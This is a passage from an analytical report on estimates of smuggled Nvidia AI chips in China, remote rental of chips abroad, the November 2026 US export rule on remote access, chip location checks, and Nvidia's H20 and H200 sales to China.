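| Megaspeed's missing chips: none or all in China | 434,000 | 790,000 |
| Accuracy of reports: 61% or 94% | 467,000 | 719,000 |
| Super Micro servers: half or all in China | 499,000 | 725,000 |

Varying the detection rate changes the estimate sixfold, while no other input changes it even twofold. Epoch gives two ranges for this rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. Their medians are almost identical (25% and 24.5%), so the discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate. It does affect the low end, where a rate of 80% would reduce the hand calculation to about 191,000.

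### Counting the sellers

The method for the Chinese end is to multiply the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) did this for 2024, and Epoch AI adopted most of its figures. The working paper, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, started from the roughly 70 sellers that The Wall Street Journal had counted. It allowed for about half to double that number, 38 to 150, because some of these sellers might have had no real chips or several shopfronts each, and others might not advertise. It assumed that each seller sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

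Using rough middle values for both ranges, 75 sellers at 1,560 chips a year each would have sold 117,000 chips in 2024. Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that users arrange their own imports of the rest. Dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 143,000 smuggled chips. But multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million, so the total is very uncertain.

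The uncertainty in the total also depends on how closely different sellers' sales rise and fall together. Epoch assumes they are partly correlated. Full correlation would make the range of possible totals very wide, while with independent sales the highs and lows would mostly cancel out and the range would be far too narrow. Epoch also widened its range for the number of sellers in 2025 to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters were counting them that year, and raised the upper limit on sales for April to July 2025 to allow for sellers as large as Gate of the Era.

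The resale-side estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. This is reasonably close to the export-side estimate of 530,000. But with intervals this wide, the two ranges would have overlapped unless one estimate was badly wrong, so their agreement is fairly weak evidence.

Epoch combines the two estimates by averaging their simulated totals, giving more weight to the export side because indictments include specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and a high draw on one side pulls up the average even when the other draw is ordinary. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two sides' errors are largely independent. Both sides rely on some of the same newspaper investigations, so their errors are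 not fully independent, and the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Where the 25% comes from

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI bases its estimate of the detection rate on studies of other offences, which found that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It argues that chip smuggling is more like these offences than like drug smuggling, because it depends on false paperwork. Epoch also points out that detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment, since one arrest can expose years of earlier deals.

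The comparison is reasonable but loose. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much evasion they normally miss. No equivalent exists for companies that buy AI servers.

Using a single detection rate for schemes of every size is also questionable. A company that buys $2.5 billion of servers is much more likely to attract attention than someone carrying A100s in a suitcase. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators find 60% of the trade in schemes the size of Super Micro's and 10% of the trade in smaller ones. The hand calculation then gives 215,000 for the large schemes and 240,000 for the small ones, or 455,000 in all. Dividing everything by 0.25 instead assumes that for each detected scheme as large as Super Micro's, about three more of that size remain hidden.

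Cases from past years are still coming to light. Greg Lui's arrest in October 2026 concerned more than $300 million of servers from 2023 and 2024, which Epoch's April list did not include. At the price per server Lui allegedly paid in one order, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips if each server held eight. Epoch noted a long gap between BIS's hold on shipments to Super Micro's customer and the public indictment.

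How much smuggling is detected also depends heavily on who is looking. C4ADS searched three years of trade records and found shipments worth about 0.5% of what the Super Micro customer allegedly bought in two years.

### Doubtful cases and double counting

Most of the 282,000 H100-equivalents are unproven. Prosecutors expressly trace $510 million of Super Micro servers to China. At the average price in Epoch AI's table, that would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of what Epoch lists for the case. Epoch cites a plea agreement for only one quantity on its list, the one for Hao Global.

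Ting-Wei Sun's guilty plea makes the Super Micro scheme much harder to doubt, but a conspiracy charge doesn't require prosecutors to establish how many servers arrived. Thailand's limited data-centre capacity is better evidence on that point. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), the buyer was reportedly a Bangkok company called OBON. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. It is therefore hard to believe that OBON was using most of them there, which supports counting well over half as diverted.

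The evidence on Megaspeed has become more confusing since Epoch's estimate. Later in 2026, Nvidia said it had visited more of the company's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many it found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. But Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, the hand calculation drops from 612,000 to about 434,000.

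Two people who know a Megaspeed executive told The Information that the executive had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than the 157,000 chips in Epoch's whole list, though Grunewald notes that it is unclear how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases. If the figure is accurate, and the chips are not already on the list and were smuggled in the same two years, known cases would total nearly 400,000 chips. It would be a mistake to still divide that total by 0.25, because a discovery this large would also mean that much less of the trade had been hidden.

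Double counting is probably a small problem. The Super Micro servers likely overlap with the sales that the Financial Times reported, but this does not inflate the total, because Epoch averages the export and sales estimates instead of adding them. An overlap within the list of alleged exports would inflate it. The most likely source of such an overlap is the brokers and small traders in both tables, who may have bought from one of the larger schemes, but together they account for only about 9,200 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the list.

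### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023 they had estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would bring in more than 12,500 that year. They raised their estimate elevenfold after reporters found brokers handling thousands of chips at a time.

Besides the sellers, their model covers a second route, in which real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order chips openly and pass some of them on. They assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting between 40% and 99%. They gave this route only about a 20% chance of being in large-scale use in 2024. The later allegations against Megaspeed and Aperia, both cloud companies, suggest this may have been too low. On the other hand, they warn that they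 concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and so probably underestimated the difficulties.

They also checked their estimate against advertisements on three Chinese websites, where they found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips. The listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual chips, which implies close to 100,000 chips on offer in December 2024. They call the data patchy and likely unreliable, and some listings may be fake. The advertised total also measures stock at one moment, while the estimate covers a year's trade, so the similar size of the two numbers may be partly coincidence.

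*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, extended the count to 2025. Its simulation gave a median of 312,000 smuggled H100-equivalents for that year. The median was 240,000 before the Super Micro charges became public, so that one case raised it by 30%.

| Estimate (medians) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 chips; 103,000 H100-equivalents | none | none |
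| ChinaTalk | relies on the CNAS figure | 216,000 chips; 312,000 H100-equivalents | 452,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 chips; 159,000 H100-equivalents | 280,000 chips; 480,000 H100-equivalents | 466,000 chips; 663,000 H100-equivalents |

ChinaTalk reached 452,000 by adding its own 312,000 to the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, counting each of those 140,000 as one H100. But Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third of them were older A100s. With that mix, the 2024 figure is 103,000 and the total falls to 415,000. ChinaTalk also added the two years' low ends and high ends to get its range of 193,500 to 1.345 million. That range is too wide for a 90% interval unless both years' estimates are wrong in the same direction.

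Epoch AI's total is higher because it includes more chips and faster ones. Epoch assumes that a larger share of the 2024 chips were H100s or H200s, and that about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells such as the B200. The assumption about Blackwells seems well founded, since the Super Micro indictment, the audit of Megaspeed and the Financial Times all point to large numbers of them.

The three estimates share much of their basis, so their similarity is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS number, and Epoch adapted its resale model from the CNAS model.

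### A check from customs records

Trade statistics offer a more independent test. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap because exporters in Malaysia have a strong reason to misdescribe restricted servers, while importers in China have much less reason to, since Chinese law does not forbid the trade.

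At the prices in Epoch's list of cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer if importers declared black-market prices. The figure covers only one country and only servers declared to Chinese customs, so it is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand.

At least part of the gap may have innocent explanations. Countries' trade figures often disagree when goods pass through a third port, because the importer may record where the goods originated while the exporter records only their next stop. Some of the servers may also not have held AI chips. Still, a gap this large makes it unlikely that only a few thousand chips were smuggled.

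Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This is closer to Epoch's estimate than it sounds, since 660,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, though a far larger share of China's. Epoch also doubted, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, that smuggling could supply the millions of chips Chinese companies would need to come close to the largest American cloud companies.

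### Smuggling in 2026

No public total covers 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists the group's work up to mid-November and includes no estimate newer than April's. Smuggling has evidently continued. Besides the B300s in China Telecom's network, Chinese financing documents appear to show that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to Bloomberg reporting that Grunewald cites, the servers belong to a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

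The volume of smuggling could have risen or fallen. Epoch AI suggested in April that the break-up of several large smuggling operations might reduce it, and that looser American rules might reduce demand for smuggled chips. The looser rules have probably had little effect so far. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China lawfully since Washington agreed to the sales in December 2025. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so those chips provide about a twelfth of the computing power that Epoch thinks smugglers brought in during 2025.

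## Enforcement, and Chinese firms' use of chips abroad

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's fastest chips without bringing them into China by renting them in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia or Singapore, and working on them over a network. Officials call this remote access. It was generally lawful until 19 November 2026, and by then it had probably become a larger source of computing power than smuggling. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research institute, puts rented foreign capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000.

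### Renting chips in Malaysia

Suppose a cloud company with no Chinese parent installs a few hundred Nvidia servers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and leases them to a Chinese developer. The developer's engineers log in from Beijing, copy over their code and training data, and start training a model. Most of the data traffic during training is between chips in the same building, so the distance to Beijing hardly slows the work. When training ends, the engineers download the model's weights and have the same model they would have got from chips in Beijing.

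The developer could not buy the servers and put them in Johor itself, because the October 2023 rule applies to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate. But it could rent them, because BIS did not regard computing power as an export. BIS took that position on cloud computing in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export controls cover goods, software and technology that cross a border, and a customer who runs a calculation on a foreign machine receives only the result. BIS left the opinion in place when it first restricted AI chips in 2022.

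### How much Chinese companies rent

The Institute for Progress estimated China's total AI computing power, from all sources, at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026. Rented foreign capacity would then be a little over a fifth of the total. The institute expected rented capacity to reach 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, or almost a third. It made that forecast before BIS changed the rules, so the 2027 figure is an estimate of what Chinese companies might have rented under the old rules. Outsiders can't easily check the institute's figures because leases are private contracts, and the institute used the figures to argue for tighter restrictions.

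Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing power, has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to Financial Times reporting cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Tencent is due to get access to 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. The GB300 is from the same Blackwell generation as the B200, which Epoch counts as about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, Tencent's chips would equal about 15,000 H100s. Reaching the institute's estimate of 1 million would take nearly seventy deals of that size, so either many large leases have gone unreported or the estimate is too high.

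A New York Times count suggests that many leases have gone unreported. Companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers built at least 29 of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the count, which is relayed in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026). By the end of September 2026, American investors, including banks, hedge funds and managers of state pensions, had put almost $7.5 billion into companies with such ties. The count doesn't give the share of each data centre's chips that Chinese companies use, so one with a single small Chinese customer counts the same as one that ByteDance fills.

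### From a legal loophole to a rule

Officials became more concerned about remote access after Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. K3 scored nearly as high as the latest American systems. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, BIS's enforcement arm began to draw up two lists of countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The first was of countries with black markets that move chips into China, and the second was of countries with chips that Chinese companies used remotely. The second list was unusual work for an enforcement office because this remote use was legal.

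It was also unclear whether BIS had the power to do anything about the second list, because Congress had based its authority on the movement of physical goods. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, 369 to 22, to give the Commerce Department explicit authority over cloud access to restricted technology. In mid-November the Senate had still not passed it. The Commerce Department had meanwhile shelved draft rules of its own, including one to limit chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

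In early November, before BIS released its rule on 16 November, Nvidia told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026). They could still earn almost half their revenue from Chinese customers. Chinese AI companies expected tighter restrictions, and by 12 November some had contacted data-centre operators abroad to reserve capacity (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026).

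### The rule of 19 November 2026

The rule avoids much of the doubt about the authority of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) by controlling chips according to what their owner will do with them. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies covered by the October 2023 rule, chiefly those with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls this "a logical extension of existing controls", since such companies already needed a licence to own the chips.

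A significant volume is more than 12 million TPP in total. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s,

or about 95 servers with eight chips each. With chips as fast as the B200 it is only about 300 chips, or 38 servers. Tencent's planned capacity in Indonesia would be about twenty times the threshold.

BIS adds together "linked" data centres, so an operator can't escape the threshold just by dividing chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator has two sites that each rent 500 H100s to Chinese customers. Each site supplies about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit, but if the operator runs them as one system, the total is 15.8 million and both need a licence. Cloud companies commonly link their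 sites in this way, so for many of them the whole network will count as one data centre. An operator could keep separate sites for Chinese customers, but supplying 1 million H100-equivalents this way would take more than 1,300 sites, each just below the threshold.

The second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that someone will divert them. This closes the gap that made Southeast Asia useful to smugglers. Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are due monthly.

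The two parts overlap, and some examples may help:

| Advanced chips going to | Licence since 19 November 2026? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American company's data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| An American company's data centre in Malaysia that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the use |
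| A Japanese company's data centre in Japan that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the use |
| The same Japanese data centre, if it rents out only 500 H100s and is not linked to others | No |

Chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies need a licence, but they are not banned. BIS will decide on applications case by case and has not announced a presumption of denial.

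The rule also covers chips that are already in place. If a data centre starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold after it has received its chips, the change of use requires a licence. A data centre that was already doing so must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This is the rule's weakest point legally, because an operator who signs a new customer has not obviously exported or transferred anything. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access deployments significant but contestable. The threat of restrictions may still work, because an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has to stay on good terms with BIS, whatever a court might decide about the chips it has now.

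BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception is hard to enforce. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs very large recommender systems and also develops advanced AI models, and the same chips can do both. To tell the two uses apart, a cloud provider would have to look closely at what its customers were running, which customers generally don't want.

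### Who checks, and how

BIS can investigate a buyer before granting a licence, and after a shipment it can send officials to check whether the goods are at the location stated in the paperwork. For checks abroad, BIS depends on the host government's cooperation. An inspection can fail if dummy servers are put in place of the real ones, as alleged in the Super Micro case.

To check on remote access, an inspector has to find out who is using the chips, even if the chips are exactly where they should be. This involves reading leases and usage records, and tracing the owners of a customer that may be a newly registered company in Singapore with a parent in Shenzhen. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another Washington research group, has called for stronger checks on the identity and ownership of companies that rent computing capacity. The November rule leaves most of this work to industry.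 It requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including direct and indirect ownership. Not asking doesn't protect them, because "knowledge" in American export rules includes awareness of a high probability.

BIS probably doesn't have enough people and money for its own share of the work. Congress gave the bureau $191 million for fiscal year 2024 to cover licensing and enforcement for every kind of product it controls. The buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly spent thirteen times as much on servers in two years. Licensing officers must now also handle applications for five countries that used to need few or no licences, and applications from data centres worldwide.

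The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also lost standing in Washington. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. The Straits Times describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Those reports don't prove that it had, but restricted chips were certainly still getting through. In October 2026, a Chinese university with deep ties to the military bought H200s despite being on a US export blacklist, according to procurement records that AsiaOne cites.

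### Asking a chip where it is

A chip could also report its own location, which would save inspectors many visits. GPS is a poor fit, since its signals are weak inside a data centre and a smuggler can fake them. The more promising method measures time. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the silicon, and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after *t* seconds, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

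d ≤ c × t ÷ 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The division by 2 is there because the message travels both ways.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A signal needs at least 17 milliseconds to travel there and back, and in practice at least 26, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre. A chip in Johor can reply to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. A reply that fast proves that the chip is not in Shenzhen, provided the key is still secret. A smuggler can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer.

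A slow reply proves little, since a busy network may have caused it. A disconnected chip doesn't reply at all, and a lawful user doing secret work may have good reason to disconnect one. So the method can confirm that some chips are where they should be, but it can only raise suspicion about the rest, which someone still has to inspect in person. It also needs trusted servers fairly close to the chips, especially near China's borders, where a few milliseconds' difference in reply time can mean that a chip is in a different country. Someone who extracts the key from a chip in Shenzhen can use a computer in Johor to reply in its place.

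The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, called for location checks on export-controlled AI chips within six months of becoming law, and for exporters to tell BIS when they learn that chips have been diverted. Nvidia has since built its own system, Fleet Intelligence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that the company had deployed it to help detect and prevent smuggling (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A system like this is most useful if the chips' owner can't switch it off, because smugglers would want to.

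Location checks would not have prevented remote access to chips abroad. A check on the GB300s that Tencent plans to use in Indonesia would correctly show that they are in Indonesia.

### Nvidia's change of position

For years Nvidia and its CEO, Jensen Huang, maintained that the company's most advanced chips were not being diverted to China, as NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) recounts. Huang reversed that position on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

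Despite the admission, Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He also stood by his earlier belief that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the missing chips, had not diverted any. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public with his earlier denials, and he replied, "It was not a lie."

Given their timing, the denials look careless at best. Huang told the committee that he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after inspections in which, Huang said, Megaspeed seemed reluctant to let Nvidia look at some of the boxes. Also in 2025, Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had no evidence of any diversion. That may have been literally true, since Megaspeed's reluctance doesn't prove smuggling, but Nvidia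 evidently had grounds for suspicion that it did not share.

Huang, who had briefly lost his post as chief executive in November over an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, promised to cooperate with investigators. Nvidia had by then set up an export control committee, to which its trade compliance team now reports, according to *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026). But Huang also told the senators that Nvidia can't control how its chips move through the supply chain. This is a fair description, since Nvidia sells through server makers and cloud companies, but it is also the main argument for the kind of outside checks that Nvidia had long presented as unnecessary.

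### Objections and early effects

Data-centre operators in Asia complain mainly of lost business. "It will definitely hurt business" was one response to Nvidia's 51% requirement, and sellers soon became stricter than either that requirement or the BIS rule. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, 2026). By 26 November, sellers had reportedly told some cloud companies that they would supply no chips if any capacity went to Chinese companies (Stan, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, 2026). The rule lets an operator rent Chinese customers the equivalent of about 758 H100s without a licence. But a seller gains little from a buyer's small Chinese contracts and could lose a great deal if they turned out to be larger than stated.

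Rental prices for the B300 fell within days, and the head of Liquid Compute said that data centres in Asia were looking for customers in the United States instead (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). The fall suggests that Chinese customers had made up a large part of demand in the region, though a week of prices is weak evidence. The operators' complaint is also weaker if they can find other customers, as they seem able to do, though at lower prices.

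Host governments have reason to object to how the rule treats their companies. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for every advanced chip, while an American competitor in the same city doesn't. Malaysia had also acted against diversion itself, by requiring a permit from July 2025 for exports and transshipments of American AI chips. BIS responds that these countries present an unacceptable risk of diversion, and the criminal cases partly support this. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, which gives host governments a reason to be careful about complaining.

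China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). BIS says it has only aligned its treatment of remote access with the existing limits on shipping the chips.

A more awkward objection for BIS is that renting had advantages for the United States. An operator can cut off a tenant, and American inspectors might be able to see the rented chips, whereas smuggled chips are permanently out of reach. Closing the legal route may lead some customers to buy smuggled chips. Even before the rule, the black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million, as Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and traders in China had begun to stockpile restricted chips because they expected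 a crackdown. Yet smugglers would struggle to replace everything that Chinese companies rent. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have started to move money meant for Nvidia chips to Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026).

Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) notes that Trump's cabinet was divided over how to deal with the chips reaching China. The meeting did not remove the rule, and two weeks later Chinese companies were still revising their budgets to account for it. It is still unclear how strict the rule will be in practice, because BIS decides case by case and the administration can approve most applications or almost none without changing the text. The administration has reversed itself before,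 over the H20 in 2025.

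## How Chinese buyers moved from Nvidia to Chinese chips

Smuggling and renting let Chinese companies keep using Nvidia's chips. The companies could also buy chips designed in China, but most preferred not to while Nvidia could sell them better ones. Between 2022 and 2025, Nvidia lost its best legal product for China three times. The October 2022 rule stopped sales of the A100 and H100. The October 2023 rule stopped sales of the A800 and H800, the versions with slower links that Nvidia had made for China. In April 2025, Washington stopped sales of their replacement, the H20.

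A company planning a data centre wants a supplier it can count on for several years, and by 2025 Nvidia could not promise that in China. Even buyers who preferred Nvidia's chips had good reason to place some orders with a second supplier, and AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, was subject to the same export rules.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under the limits of October 2023. The chip does 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

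296 × 8 = 2,368.

For a chip with a die as large as the H20's, the band in which exporters must notify BIS starts at 2,400. The H20 computes at about 15% of the H100's speed, but it reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3.35. It was therefore poor for training but good for inference (running finished models), where much of the time is spent reading memory.

Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s in 2024 for $12 billion, or $12,000 each. Nvidia then reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to April 2025, which would be about 380,000 more chips at the same price. Together, those 1.38 million H20s would be only about as fast as 200,000 H100s in 8-bit calculations.

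On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that buyers would use the chip in supercomputers. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and parts it could not use elsewhere. In July, after Jensen Huang had lobbied President Trump, the administration said it would grant licences after all. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales.

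H20 sales did not recover. Nvidia sold about $50 million of the chips in the quarter to October 2025, roughly 1% of what it sold in the quarter when the licence requirement began, and said large orders had not come in. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

### Beijing's steps against Nvidia

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain whether the H20 contained a "back door" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location checks, such as those in the Chip Security Act. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

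In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips, and that centres less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips. The Financial Times also reported that some local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, because those chips used more power for the same work.

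The security concern may be genuine, but these measures also guaranteed customers for Chinese designers, who need sales to pay for their next chips and users to find faults in the current ones. The government also put money into supply, setting up the third phase of its national chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese economist who credits the industry's progress partly to such funds, along with national research programmes and local government support.

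### Permission for the H200

ABC News reports that Trump and Xi discussed chip purchases at their summit in South Korea in October 2025. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. This was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's. The H200's memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second is well within the limits that BIS set for case-by-case review in January 2026.

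The US government collects its 25% through an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they go to the United States before they go to China, and the importer pays the tariff when they arrive in the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

BIS approved licences quickly. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026 list licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to export. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports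 that Tencent and its subsidiaries could receive 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Tencent, Alibaba and two other approved buyers, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added some of the approved buyers to that list only after BIS had cleared their licences.

China's government was the tighter constraint on purchases. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they might get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models, according to The Information, as cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The total could be under 200,000, and the officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

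Companies also had to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland, as James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). They could put the chips in Hong Kong, but the city lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so half a million of them would need up to 350 megawatts, not counting cooling.

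### How many H200s arrived

Few H200s reached the mainland. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By early November, "several" large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, which is consistent with Grunewald's estimate of about 40,000 in total.

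| H200s and similar chips for China | Number |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to send | 3.4 million |
| BIS licensed, including AMD chips | 879,868 |
| Reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Most that China's government was reportedly ready to admit | under 200,000 |
| Lawfully in mainland China | about 40,000 |

Nvidia's accounts show that it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At about $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips. This would fit the figures above if somewhat less than half had reached the mainland and the rest were waiting in Hong Kong or elsewhere.

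It is much harder to reconcile with 600,000 chips in storage, which would have cost about $15 billion. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sales to China, or the two anonymous people who gave Reuters the figure may have been wrong. In August, after the first shipments, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, as Stan notes in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).

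On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why or for how long. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said only that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

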